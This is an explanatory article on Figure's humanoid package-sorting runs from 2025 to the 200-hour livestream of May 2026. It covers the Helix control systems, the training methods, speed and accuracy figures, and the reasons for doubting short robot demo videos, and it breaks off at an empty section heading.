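# Figure's humanoid package-sorting runs: from one hour in 2025 to more than 24 hours in May 2026

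## Figure, its robots and the package-sorting task

On 13 May 2026 the American robotics company Figure began a livestream of its humanoid robots sorting packages beside a conveyor belt. It had planned an eight-hour test, the length of a working shift. The run passed 24 hours the next day, by which time the robots had sorted more than 28,000 packages, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. It ended on 21 May, at 200 hours. Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported "zero failures" for the first day. The company defines a failure as an event that stops the team of robots from doing the task. A single package that a robot drops, misses or lays the wrong way round counts as an error, not a failure.

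### The company and its robots

Adcock founded Figure in 2022. He came to robotics from other businesses, including the recruitment site Vettery and Archer Aviation, which builds electric air taxis. Figure is based in San Jose, California. When it announced its Series C funding round in September 2025, it said its goal was to ship humanoid robots "with human level intelligence". The round brought in more than $1 billion in commitments and valued the company at $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion in February 2024. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock published in December, still gives $39 billion as the latest valuation.

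Figure announced its first robot, Figure 01, in March 2023 as a commercially viable general-purpose humanoid, though the machine existed only as a picture at the time (Ackerman, 2023, *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*). Figure 02 followed in August 2024. By then the company had tried it on a BMW production line in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to collect data and train it for factory work, according to Martin in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*, a blog post published by the chipmaker Nvidia, an investor in Figure. Figure 03 appeared in October 2025 with new hands and cameras, wireless charging and a design reworked for mass production. Figure 02 did the package-sorting tests of 2025, and Figure 03 did the long run of 2026. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that by November 2026 the company had built its 1,000th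 Figure 03 and finished designing a Figure 04.

Figure had a commercial reason to teach its robots to handle parcels. In February 2025 it posted a 90-second video of a robot picking and sorting small packages at a conveyor, which hinted at a customer in logistics. Two months later Davalos (2025), in *UPS in talks with startup Figure AI to deploy humanoid robots*, reported that UPS had been discussing a partnership with Figure since the previous year. The report relied on anonymous sources, UPS would not discuss possible vendors, and it was unclear which jobs the humanoids would do. Davalos also mentioned doubts about whether Figure had exaggerated its work for BMW. Those doubts matter because Figure has published few numbers from its deployments, as Modern Robotics & A.I. notes. With package sorting, outsiders can at least count how many packages lie with their barcodes towards the scanner.

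### The job at the conveyor

At a parcel centre, packages arrive in a heap, and a scanner further down the line has to read each barcode before the machinery can send the package to the right lane. Somebody therefore has to take the packages out of the heap one at a time, which the trade calls "singulation", and place each on a belt with its barcode facing the scanner. Feeding the sorting machine in this way is called "induction". *Vision Based Picking System for Automatic Express Package Dispatching* (2019) describes packages reaching a human worker at random angles and partly on top of one another, and the worker turning over any that hide their labels.

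Other robotics groups now use versions of this task as a test, though which side of the package should face up varies. In *RLHND* (2026), a paper on tracking human hands for robot learning, a two-handed robot picks up a plastic bag, flips it so that the barcode faces up and passes it from one hand to the other on its way to the next rail. The robot in the *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) is instead instructed to flip a package if its label faces up.

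All of this is dull, easy work for a person. Amazon's experience with a related job is probably the best guide to why it is hard for a robot. Amazon's Robin fleet, made up of fixed arms that lift packages by suction, sorts several million packages a day, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). The packages include rigid boxes, soft plastic mailing bags and semi-rigid containers, and a grip that works on one may fail on another. Many lie partly or wholly under others, so the cameras capture at most a corner or an edge.

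Even a robot built only to handle packages gets some of them wrong. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, ran two million picks in Amazon test cells, half with the existing method for choosing where to grip and half with an improved one. With the existing method, the arm missed 2.23% of picks (the package never reached its destination). In another 4.49% of cases, the software found no grip that the arm could carry out without a collision or an impossible movement, and in 0.84% the arm picked up more than one package. The improved method cut the misses to 1.80% and left the other two rates roughly unchanged. Much of the trouble comes from the packages' surfaces, because a suction cup needs a flat patch to seal against and a crumpled bag often has none.

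Amazon's arms also have two advantages over Figure's robots. The belt under the heap stands still while the arm picks, and the pick counts as a success once the package lands on a small mobile robot. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes a task in which the belt keeps moving. The robot has to decide when to reach as well as where, keep track of the other packages, and then turn the one in its hands so that the label shows.

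Soft packages cause the most trouble when a robot has to turn them over. The *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* splits the work into grasping the package, judging whether it needs flipping, flipping it with both arms if so, and pushing it into the target area, repeating these steps until the table is empty. Unlike a box, a soft bag can sag or fold as the arm sets down one corner, and it may come to rest with the label only half visible. The robot then has to detect the problem and try again. Figure also found the variety of package sizes, shapes, weights and stiffness difficult to reproduce in a simulator, which makes turning hard to practise there.

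### Policies, demonstrations and remote control

Figure's robots rely on a policy, a trained neural network that turns what a robot senses into movements, because no programmer could write a rule for every way a mailing bag can crumple. The cameras capture the scene, the network outputs a short series of movements, the joints carry them out, and the cycle repeats. In the system Figure described in 2025, each series consisted of commands at a rate of 200 a second.

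The policy learns from recorded demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. A person steers the robot through the job many times while a computer stores the camera images and the movements the person commanded. Training then adjusts the network until, given a stored image, it outputs a movement close to the one the person commanded at that moment. The *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report*, for example, describes about 47 hours of parcel sorting in some 2,752 recordings, or roughly a minute each.

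A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors can add up. The network's movements never match the person's exactly, so each one leaves the robot somewhere slightly different from where the person would have been. Eventually the robot may face a situation unlike those in its training, which researchers call out of distribution, and its behaviour then becomes unreliable. This could happen with a bag half off the edge of the belt if the recordings included no such case.

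The choice of demonstrations can reduce the problem. Figure discarded recordings in which the operator was slow, missed the package or failed. It kept those in which the operator corrected something that had gone wrong by chance, but not through the operator's own mistake. These recordings show the network how to recover, which flawless ones would not. Figure also worked with its operators to make them all handle packages in much the same way, so that the network would not have to learn from conflicting habits.

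Video of people's hands is a newer source of examples. The policy in *RLHND* learned from both human and robot recordings, with software that located the hands in the human ones. Figure has since taken the same approach on a far larger scale. In August 2026 it launched Index, a platform for gathering recordings of people at work, which had collected 37.5 million videos by November, Koetsier reported. Index played no part in the package run, which took place three months before the platform launched.

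Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, often with a virtual-reality headset. It has two different uses in robotics, and much of the confusion about humanoid videos comes from mixing them up. During training, people steer the robot through the task to provide demonstrations for its policy. The robot is still autonomous if the policy alone chooses its movements afterward. During a public demonstration, an operator can control the robot in place of the policy, and the audience sees the same machine making much the same movements.

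People have controlled humanoid robots in demonstrations often enough to justify some suspicion. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that human operators were controlling Tesla's Optimus robots when they tended bar in 2024, because the hardware could do the job but the software could not. When the company 1X launched its household robot Neo in October 2025, a person off to the side was steering it, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* to assume little unless the company explicitly calls a robot completely autonomous. Figure explicitly called its robots completely autonomous in the May 2026 run.

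A robot can also fall between working alone and being steered by a person throughout. Someone might watch a screen and take over for a few seconds when the robot gets stuck, or clear a jammed package by hand. Either would be an intervention, meaning any human action, remote or on site, that helps the robots continue. A robot that needs one intervention every three hours will look fully autonomous in almost any shorter video.

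### Why the length of a run matters

A short clip reveals little about how often a robot makes mistakes. Suppose a robot misses 1.8% of its packages, the rate of Amazon's improved arms, and each miss is independent. A clip of twenty packages would have about a 70% chance of showing no misses (0.982^20). Over a thousand packages, the same robot would miss about eighteen and have almost no chance of a clean record. The technology journalist James Vincent told Science Friday that companies often edit their videos selectively. A company can also speed up the playback, which hides how slowly the robot moves. If it films several takes, it can post the one that went well, which a continuous livestream prevents.

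Clips usually end too soon to show the consequences of a miss. Li and colleagues distinguish packages that stay on or fall back onto the belt, which take time to attempt again, from packages that fall off it. A package on the floor may be damaged or lost, or may block the equipment, and a person has to deal with it. Dropping one package an hour out of the robot's reach is a minor problem in a ten-minute test, but after a day without help it leaves two dozen packages on the floor.

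A long run also exposes a policy to many more arrangements of the heap, including odd ones that nobody demonstrated, so the policy has more chances to end up out of distribution. But the location stays the same. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure of a robot is large-scale, quantitative testing in real-world environments, and that transferring a skill to new objects and settings is among the hardest parts. Two hundred hours at one station can provide the scale, but they are little evidence of how well the robot would work even at the next station.

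Battery life and heat also limit how long a humanoid can work. Fortune (2024) reported that many humanoids could run for only four or five hours on a charge, so an eight-hour shift would have required at least one recharge or one replacement robot. Electric motors also heat up with use, and a joint that stays cool enough through two minutes of lifting may be too hot after two hours, forcing the robot to slow down or stop. Figure claims that Figure 03 can work almost continuously as long as it can step onto a charging mat for part of the time. Testing that claim requires a run much longer than one battery charge.

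Charging creates a further difficulty because another robot must take over for the work to continue without a pause, an exchange known as a handoff. No two robots are quite identical. Their cameras sit at slightly different angles, and their joints respond a little differently to the same command. Figure acknowledges that such small variations can degrade a policy unless something corrects for them. Each handoff therefore runs the same policy on a slightly different robot while the heap of packages keeps moving.

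## From the first conveyor tests to one uninterrupted hour, February to June 2025

Figure introduced its Helix control system in February 2025 and, about a week later, published a first report on using Helix to sort packages. It published a second report on 7 June, with an hour of video. Almost every number from this period comes from those two reports, in which Figure measured its own robots on its own equipment.

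Figure AI's *Helix* describes a system of two networks that run at different speeds. System 2 has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and processes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language seven to nine times a second. It condenses them into a list of numbers representing what the robot should do. System 1 has 80 million parameters. It combines that list with the latest images and the robot's posture, and outputs new target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Both networks run on processors inside the robot.

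Helix controlled only the upper body. Its successor Helix-02, which ran the robots in 2026, also controls walking and balance. Figure had trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings and shown two robots putting away groceries that did not appear in those recordings. Package sorting is a narrower job, but the robot has to do it fast. The instruction also stays the same all day, which is probably why Figure concentrated on improving System 1.

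### Depth, calibration and eight hours of demonstrations

Figure compared versions of the policy in February using a measure it called effective throughput, the rate at which the robot handled packages divided by the rate in the human demonstrations it had learned from. A value of 1.1 means the robot was 10% faster than the demonstrations. Time spent resetting the system lowers the value. The measure is less useful for judging endurance because it does not give the seconds per package or distinguish a robot that reset itself from one that a person had to reset.

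The largest reported gain came from depth perception. Helix had originally used images from a single viewpoint, in which a small package nearby can look much like a large one farther away. With two cameras side by side, a near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the size of the shift indicates the distance. Figure merged the images from both cameras inside the network, at several levels of detail, so the network could learn to use this shift. It merged them early enough that the second camera added little computation later on.

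Figure reported 60% more throughput with stereo vision than without it. The robot could also pick up flat envelopes, although the training recordings contained none. Stereo vision plausibly helped with this because an envelope lies only a few millimetres above the belt, so a small error in judging its height leaves the fingers closing on air or pressing into the belt.

Self-calibration dealt with the differences between one robot and the next. A robot normally works out where its hand is from the angles of its joints, so an error of one degree at the shoulder puts a hand 70 centimetres away about 1.2 centimetres off. Technicians can measure and correct such errors on each machine, but the work grows with the fleet. Figure instead trained a network to estimate the position and orientation of both hands from the robot's own camera images while it worked. The company then took a policy trained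 on one robot's data, ran it on several others, and reported a "comparable level" of performance on all of them. It gave no numbers for this, which matters because the 2026 run depended on several robots taking turns with the same job.

Figure also tested the effect of leaving out slow and failed demonstrations. A policy trained on the filtered set had 40% higher throughput than one trained on the unfiltered set, despite having a third less data. Eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough for a usable policy. If those eight hours were the filtered set in the comparison, the unfiltered set was about twelve hours. Figure concluded that for a single job, the quality and consistency of the data matter much more than the quantity, though its own June results complicated that conclusion.

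### Sport mode

A policy that imitates people also copies their pace, and people tend to be slow when they control a robot remotely. Figure's fix, which it calls "sport mode", needs no retraining and works on the short series of movements that the policy outputs, called an action chunk.

Suppose a chunk has 200 steps and the robot carries out 200 steps a second, so the chunk takes one second. The chunk is in effect a table with a row for each step and a column for each quantity under control, such as the bend of a finger. Sport mode replaces it with a table of 160 rows that describes the same movement. Each new row covers 1.25 old ones, so most new rows fall between two old rows, and the software blends the two. Counting from zero, new row 1 lies at position 1.25 in the old table, so it is three quarters old row 1 and one quarter old row 2. The robot still carries out 200 steps a second,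 so it finishes the 160 steps in 0.8 seconds, and the hand follows practically the same path.

Figure calls this a 20% speed-up because the movement takes 20% less time, although the hand moves 25% faster. Figure found that throughput held for speed-ups of up to 50% but dropped substantially beyond that. If 50% refers to the reduction in time, the limit is double the original speed. If it refers to the increase in speed, as is more usual, the limit is one and a half times the original. The report uses both meanings, and it is unclear which applies to the limit.

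Either way, the robot at this setting handled packages faster than the people who had trained it. At higher speeds, its motions became too imprecise and it needed frequent resets. This is partly because a hand following the same path at one and a half times the speed has 2.25 times the acceleration, and at double the speed it has four times. The motors have to supply the extra force, and when they fall short, the hand lags behind its target or swings past it.

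The lag also makes the policy's next movements worse, a problem that *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied on other robots. A hand that lags at high speed ends up in positions that the slower demonstrations never contained, so the policy has to act in situations it wasn't trained on. On a simulated task that required precision, running an ordinary policy faster cut its success rate from 83% to 55%. On an easy lifting task, the rate fell only from 100% to 95%. The sped-up policy also made grasping errors on real robots, such as picking up two cups at once.

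Their own system slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the movement is complicated, and speeds up otherwise. Sport mode, as Figure described it, shortened the whole chunk evenly. This is very easy to apply, but it speeds up the grasp as much as the reach.

Computing time sets another limit. The robot carries out one chunk while the network works on the next, and if it finishes before the next is ready, it must pause. Researchers were still working on these problems in October 2026. *FreeSpeed* (2026) resamples the output of a finished policy much as Figure did, at a rate the user sets. *AdaTempo* (2026) resamples the demonstrations before training, so that the policy learns the faster movements from the start.

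A high speed setting is risky for a robot working without help, because the shift ends if the robot stops and cannot reset itself. A person standing next to the robot could reset it quickly, losing only a few seconds of throughput.

### Memory and a sense of touch

By June the robot was handling a harder mix of packages. Figure AI's *Scaling Helix* lists plastic bags, padded envelopes and flat mailers alongside boxes, all of which the robot had to place with the barcode facing down. The report also gives the earlier policy's accuracy, which was missing in February. That policy had placed only about 70% of labels correctly, at roughly 5.0 seconds per package, on a simpler set of packages.

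The robot now flicked soft bags over instead of lifting and turning them, and pinched flat mailers between its fingers. It patted down wrinkled plastic so the scanner could read the label, and pushed one package along while reaching for the next. The policy learned these behaviors from the operators' demonstrations, without Figure programming any of them.

Figure attributed much of the improvement to three new kinds of input for System 1. It tested versions of the policy with and without them, training each on the same 60 hours of demonstrations.

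Visual memory gives the policy features from recent video frames as well as the current one. Without it, a robot that has turned a bag over and found no label may turn it back to inspect the first side again, because it has no record of the earlier turn. Visual memory also lets the policy use an earlier glimpse of a label to choose which way to turn the package. Figure found that visual memory removed the repeated inspections and saved about half a second per package.

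State history is a record of the recent positions of the robot's hands, torso and head. In the February version, the policy took in only the current state, output a chunk of actions, and then started over. Replanning more often to react faster risked losing continuity partway through a movement. With state history as an input, the policy could replan often and still continue a movement, for example by correcting its grasp as a package slipped.

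Force feedback gives the policy another input, the forces that the robot exerts on packages and the conveyor. The policy could then respond to contact by stopping a downward movement when the hand met the belt or by adjusting its grip on a rigid box. The feedback also helped keep the robot from pushing so hard against its surroundings that it lost its balance, which is not a risk for an arm bolted to the floor.

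Figure described the effects of state history and force feedback together, so its account does not show how much each contributed. With both, the robot stopped stalling, gripped boxes better, and oriented about 94% of barcodes correctly on the first attempt.

### Where the long pauses came from

Stalling was the problem that mattered most for endurance. With the simplest version of Figure's policy, which had monocular vision and no memory, the robot often stood idle for long periods. Stereo vision made its grasps cleaner but did not stop the pauses. Figure AI attributes them to the policy having no information about how long it had been in the same state.

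*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in more detail. In one example, people steer a robot arm to open a drawer. When the gripper reaches the handle, they pause, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. The images barely change during the pause, but some are paired with the instruction to wait and the last with the instruction to pull. A policy that receives only the current image cannot tell which to do.

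For example, suppose operators always hold a package still for five of the policy's decisions and move on at the sixth. The six images look alike, so a policy without memory can learn only that movement follows such an image one time in six. If it moves at random with that probability, it will wait for five decisions on average, as the operators did. But one time in six it will move immediately, possibly before the fingers have a firm hold, and about one time in 240 it will wait for thirty decisions or more ((5/6)^30). With one such hold per package and 835 packages an hour, waits that long would happen three or four times an hour and more than eighty times a day.

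Helix probably failed in a slightly different way. Figure AI trained the original system to minimise the average difference between its movements and the operators'. This favours a compromise between waiting and moving over choosing one at random. A robot with such a policy might hover or creep forward. While the scene stayed the same, the policy would keep producing much the same output, so the pause might never end.

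One solution is a longer chunk. If the chunk starts before the pause and ends after it, the policy does not have to make a new decision during the pause. In 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that policies deciding one step at a time succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for policies that carried out chunks. Pauses explain only part of the gap, since chunks also reduced the build-up of small errors. But a robot does not use new images while it carries out a chunk, and a package on a moving belt can travel a good distance before the chunk ends. Figure rejected longer chunks for this reason.

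State history solves the problem differently. If the record shows that the hand has been still for half a second, the policy can tell the end of a pause from its beginning. This should work as long as the record is longer than the pause. Figure's success is a little surprising, because Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history of observations usually perform very poorly. A longer history allows far more combinations of inputs, and a modest set of demonstrations covers few of them. Figure may have avoided this problem because the positions of the hands, torso and head are a short list of numbers, although its visual memory also used past images.

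### More demonstrations, a larger network and a misleading headline

Figure next measured how much the amount of data mattered. It trained the same network, with all the new inputs, on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations. Going from 10 to 60 hours cut the average time from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds per package and raised the share of correctly placed barcodes from 88.2% to 94.4%. (Some accounts give about 6.3 seconds as the starting point, including a graph caption from Figure that Superintelligence's *Figure.02's Groundbreaking Breakthrough*, a newsletter issue, reproduced. The 58% rise in throughput in Figure's report fits only 6.84.)

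Performance kept improving over the whole range, so Figure concluded that the policy still needed more data. This can be reconciled with its February slogan of quality over quantity, because the two experiments tested different things. In February, Figure found that adding careless demonstrations can hurt performance more than the extra data helps. In June, it kept the network the same and added hours of demonstrations, presumably equally careful ones, and found that eight or ten hours were far from enough for the harder mix of packages. The 10-hour policy was slower than the February version had been on its easier packages, but far more accurate.

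Figure then made the part of the network that produces the movements 50% larger. This brought the average down to 4.05 seconds, with accuracy "above 92%".

| Version of the policy | Seconds per package | Barcodes placed correctly | Packages per hour | Placed wrongly per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February version, simpler packages | about 5.0 | about 70% | about 720 | about 216 |
| June network, 10 hours of data | 6.84 | 88.2% | about 526 | about 62 |
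| June network, 60 hours of data | 4.31 | 94.4% | about 835 | about 47 |
| Larger June network, 60 hours of data | 4.05 | above 92% | about 889 | up to 71 |

The last two columns are calculated from Figure's averages, and they show a problem with how the company presented its results. The June report opens by pairing 4.05 seconds with about 95% of labels correctly placed, but the two numbers belong to different versions of the policy. The fastest version was somewhere above 92% accurate, and the one that reached 94.4% took 4.31 seconds. Press accounts, including Tangermann's *Watching This Humanoid Robot Sort Packages Is Quite Something*, repeated the combination.

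An error rate just under 8% is about 40% higher than one of 5.6%, but the larger network would still place more packages correctly, at least 818 an hour against 788. The extra errors are probably worth accepting if the scanner simply sends wrongly placed packages round again, but perhaps not if a person has to fetch them.

Figure did not say how many packages these averages covered, so small differences are hard to judge. It also did not name a customer or warehouse. It referred to a "logistics environment", which some coverage presented as a real workplace.

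Figure called 4.05 seconds per package close to a human operator's pace but published no human measurement for comparison. In 2026 Adcock equated human speed with about 3 seconds per package, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*. By that standard, the 2025 robot took about a third longer than a person.

### The hour of 7 June 2025

The video came while Figure was under public scrutiny. Writing in Fortune in April, Del Rey (2025) had examined the company's claims about its work at BMW, and Adcock had threatened to sue over such coverage. On 6 June Adcock appeared at a Bloomberg technology conference without a robot, while Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics showed theirs there. Asked why, he called events a waste of time and said Figure was showing its robots on video instead, according to Wallstreetcn's *"American version of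 Yushu" Figure responds to the doubts* (2025).

Figure posted the hour-long recording the next day and described it as "60 minutes of uninterrupted logistics work". It shows one Figure 02 at a conveyor, picking up packages, turning them and flattening the plastic ones. Louis Foucard, who led the project, wrote that the policy had taken six months of work, so that work had begun well before the February report. The footage released with that report showed several robots in much shorter scenes.

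Figure published no package count for the video, but at the average pace in the June report, the robot would have handled between 835 and 889 packages in an hour. If its accuracy was also average, between 47 and 71 of those packages ended up with the barcode facing the wrong way, or about one a minute. Figure did not present the hour as error-free.

Three descriptions of the recording may well all be true, but they require different evidence. Figure called the robot's work "uninterrupted", Wallstreetcn called the video unedited, and Márquez wrote in *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain* that the robot needed no direct intervention. An unedited film from a fixed camera can show that nobody touched the robot within the frame, but not whether someone was controlling or correcting it from elsewhere.

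Even so, the video was considerably better evidence than the usual clip of a minute or two. Viewers would probably have noticed if the policy had stalled for long periods several times an hour, as earlier versions apparently did. The Rundown's *Figure 02 now sorts like a pro* also noted that the robot did not overheat. An hour gives the motors time to warm up, but their temperature may still have been rising at the end.

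An hour is too short to reliably reveal rarer problems. A robot that needs help once every three hours on average, at random moments, would get through a given hour without help about 72% of the time (e^(−1/3)), but through an eight-hour shift only about 7% of the time (e^(−8/3)). An hour without help is therefore weak evidence that a robot could work a full shift without help, and it is weaker still if a company can choose which hour to publish. A robot that needs help once an hour on average has a 37% chance of getting through one hour without it, but about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. There is no sign that Figure chose its recording this way, though a recording cannot rule it out.

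An hour is much shorter than a typical humanoid robot's battery life, so the video did not show whether the robot could recharge or hand off its work to a second robot.

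## The control system and robot behind the 2026 run

A humanoid has to walk away from the conveyor to recharge or let another robot take its place. The original Helix controlled only the upper body, so it could not have made Figure 02 do that. Between the one-hour run in June 2025 and the livestream in May 2026, Figure replaced both the robot and its control system. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (27 January 2026) describes the new system.

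The report does not mention packages. Its main demonstration shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, a sequence of 61 actions over four minutes. Figure has explained how Helix-02 works in general, but readers have to infer part of how it sorts packages.

### Three networks at three speeds

A robot's balance changes when it lifts a package, and its reach changes when it takes a step. Engineers have traditionally dealt with this by writing separate programs for walking and handling objects, then switching between them in fixed stages: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. Figure considers these switches slow and brittle. In Helix-02, one network commands the arms and legs together, with a slower network above it and a faster one below.

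The slowest network, System 2, still turns an instruction into a goal for System 1, but the instruction can now involve walking, as in "Carry the bowls to the counter". The other two networks handle the footsteps and arm movements. Figure gives no speed for System 2 in Helix-02. The original version ran seven to nine times a second, and *Inside The Chip Stack Winning The Humanoid Robot Boom*, from the investor newsletter Markman Capital Insight, gives the same range for the new one.

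System 1 still outputs target joint positions 200 times a second, but they now cover the legs and feet as well as the upper body. In addition to its earlier inputs, it receives images from palm cameras and readings from the fingertips. It may not process new observations 200 times a second, because in 2025 it planned its movements in chunks, and the Helix-02 report does not specify whether it still does.

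System 0, which is new, has 10 million parameters, an eighth as many as System 1 had in the original Helix. It takes in the state of every joint and the motion of the robot's base, and sends commands to the motors that move the joints 1,000 times a second. It receives no camera images, so a package affects it only through the package's weight and the forces on the robot's body.

Adcock gave a speed of three seconds per package for the 2026 run. At that speed, System 1 produces 600 sets of targets per package and System 0 produces 3,000 sets of commands. System 2 would update the goal 21 to 27 times per package if it still runs at its original speed.

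The robot needs control systems that run at different speeds partly because it has to balance. If a robot with a centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor starts to tip, its lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second unless corrected. In that time, System 2 could respond only once or twice. System 1 could respond about forty times, which is probably enough for tipping alone.

The extra speed of System 0 probably matters more for contact. A hand moving down at one metre per second travels 5 millimetres between System 1 targets, but only 1 millimetre between System 0 commands. Because a conveyor is stiff, those few millimetres can turn a touch into an impact that shakes the whole robot.

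Helix-02 consists of three networks that work together, although Figure calls it "a single neural system". Figure trained at least one of the networks, System 0, on a separate kind of data.

### How System 0 learned to balance

Figure trained System 0 with reinforcement learning. A network tries movements, a rule scores the results, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. The rule is hard to write. For walking, engineers might award points for forward speed and subtract them for falling or jerking, but crouching and reaching would each need another rule. A network can also find odd ways to score well, such as hopping when the rule rewards only speed.

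Figure instead trained System 0 to follow recorded human movements, which gave it one goal for all of these skills. Figure retargeted more than 1,000 hours of recordings to the robot, using software to work out the joint angles a body of the robot's proportions would need to make the same movements. But a robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's, so it could copy a person's posture exactly and still fall over. System 0 therefore had to find motor commands that kept the robot both upright and close to the recorded movement.

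It did all of this in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, together they would get through 1,000 hours of movement in 18 seconds. Simulation suits balance better than package handling because a simulator can model a robot's joints and the floor fairly well, while Figure had found it hard to reproduce the variety of real packages.

A network can still learn to depend on details of the simulator that are slightly wrong. To counter this, Figure used domain randomisation, which gives each simulated environment somewhat different physical properties. These typically include friction, weight and motor strength, though Figure does not list the ones it varied. The network therefore has to learn movements that work across a range of values, which should include the real robot's.

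Figure credits this method with making System 0 work across its fleet, not just on one robot, which was important in May 2026, when several robots took turns at the conveyor. The method may also help the robots handle loads. For System 0, holding a package is much like having a heavier forearm, so a network trained with many different body weights should cope better with packages it cannot see.

System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure's engineers had written by hand. Press coverage often repeated this number, but it measures how much work went into the old controller and is little evidence of how well the new one performs. One advantage of hand-written code is that when a robot stumbles, an engineer can look for the lines responsible. Nobody can find the cause by reading System 0's ten million parameters, so the engineer has to change the training and test again. Figure does not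 include a comparison of how often robots fell under each controller, which would be much more informative than the line count.

### Cameras, fingertips and faster motors

According to Figure, each camera on Figure 03 also has twice the frame rate of those on its predecessor, with a quarter of the latency and a 60% wider field of view. Latency is the delay between an event and its image becoming available, and it matters a lot when packages are moving on a belt. If the belt moves at half a metre per second and the image is a tenth of a second old, the package is 5 centimetres from where it appears to be. Cutting the delay to a quarter reduces that gap to 1.25 centimetres. A policy can learn to aim ahead of the package, but it has less to predict when the images are fresher. Figure gives only ratios, so the actual delay is unknown.

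The palm cameras keep the package in view during the last part of the reach, when the closing hand blocks the view from the head and small errors matter most. They probably help less once the palm is pressing against the wrapping.

Each fingertip has a sensor that Figure says can detect a weight of three grams, a force of about 0.03 newtons. Figure claims this lets Helix distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to slip. This could be very useful for soft packages, since a plastic bag can give way under the fingers before they have a firm hold on its contents. The fingertips are also softer than before and touch more of the surface, which Figure says steadies their grip on plastic bags.

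But three grams is the smallest force the sensor can detect. A hand holding a half-kilogram parcel squeezes with far more force than that, so to notice a slip, the sensor has to pick up a small change in a large, steady load. Figure has not published how well it does this.

Wear is another concern over a long run. Figure developed the sensor itself because it found that those on the market could not withstand real use, but it does not say how long its own lasts. Glitchwire's *Figure's F03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure* (2026) reports three robots on the first day. If they shared the 28,000 packages equally, each robot made more than 9,000 grasps.

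The faster actuators may have made the most direct difference to speed. Figure says they can move twice as fast as before and produce more torque for their weight, and it names faster picking and placing as the most significant result. The robot is also 9% lighter. In June 2025, Figure 02 averaged 4.05 seconds per package at its fastest. To make the same movements in three seconds, a robot has to move 1.35 times as fast, with about 1.8 times the acceleration. Figure 02 became imprecise when sport mode sped it up too much, and stronger actuators plausibly raised the speed at which this happens. They cannot account for the whole gain if the robot also learned shorter movements or spent less time looking for the label.

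### One package, from image to belt

As in June 2025, the robots had to place each package with its barcode facing down. According to Glitchwire, Adcock said the robots worked directly from camera images instead of following programmed motions. These details and the Helix-02 report are enough to work out roughly how the three networks would handle one package.

System 2's task is probably the easiest, because the instruction is always the same and the goal it passes to System 1 should hardly change from one package to the next. System 2 may matter more when a robot has to leave the conveyor or take over from another one, because the goal then changes.

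System 1 receives images of the heap from the head cameras. Amazon's arms use software that compares possible grips and selects one, but Helix-02, as Figure describes it, has no separate step for this. The network converts images directly into joint targets, so an observer cannot tell which package the robot will pick up until a hand starts to move towards it.

Reaching involves the whole body. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot stretches out both arms, which together weigh 8 kilograms, moving their mass 40 centimetres forward. The robot's centre of mass then moves forward by more than 5 centimetres, and leaning the torso moves it further. A foot is perhaps 25 centimetres long, and the robot will tip if its centre of mass stays beyond the toes. While System 1 sets targets that bring the hand to the package, System 0 adjusts the commands to the ankles, knees and hips to keep the weight over the feet.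 In *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, Ticong (2026) also attributes the robot's steadiness during a reach to this whole-body control.

When a robot turned left to get packages, it raised its left hand out of the way, Adcock told Bloomberg (*Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run*, The Star, 2026). This habit may be an example of such coordination, and it may have come from the operators' demonstrations.

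As the fingers close, the palm cameras and fingertip sensors can take over from the partly blocked head cameras. System 1 can then tighten the grip or move the hand if the package starts to slide. When the package leaves the belt, its weight pulls the arm down and the body forward. System 0 doesn't receive the weight in advance, but the joints register the pull within milliseconds, and System 0 can then start to compensate.

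Next the robot has to find the barcode and turn it downwards. If the label is already underneath, the robot may never see it and has to infer from the blank sides that no turn is needed. This is hard to do from a single image, so Figure gave the 2025 policy a visual memory. The Helix-02 report mentions neither that memory nor the record of recent positions that had fixed the long pauses. Figure probably kept both, since it would have had little reason to drop them and a robot without them could hardly have kept up a pace of three seconds per package.

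Finally, the hand lowers the package until the fingertips or the arm detect contact with the belt, then lets go. The load disappears at once, so System 0 has to undo its earlier correction before the robot rocks backwards. By then, the other hand may already be reaching for the next package, as in the 2025 video. If the robot gets stuck, Helix-02 can trigger an automatic reset.

A mistake by System 1 usually means one mishandled package, which Figure would count as an error. A mistake by System 0 could make the robot fall, which is much rarer but much more serious. The package count therefore reflects System 1's performance well but System 0's only slightly. The main evidence for System 0 is that the robots have stayed upright.

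### Computing on the robot

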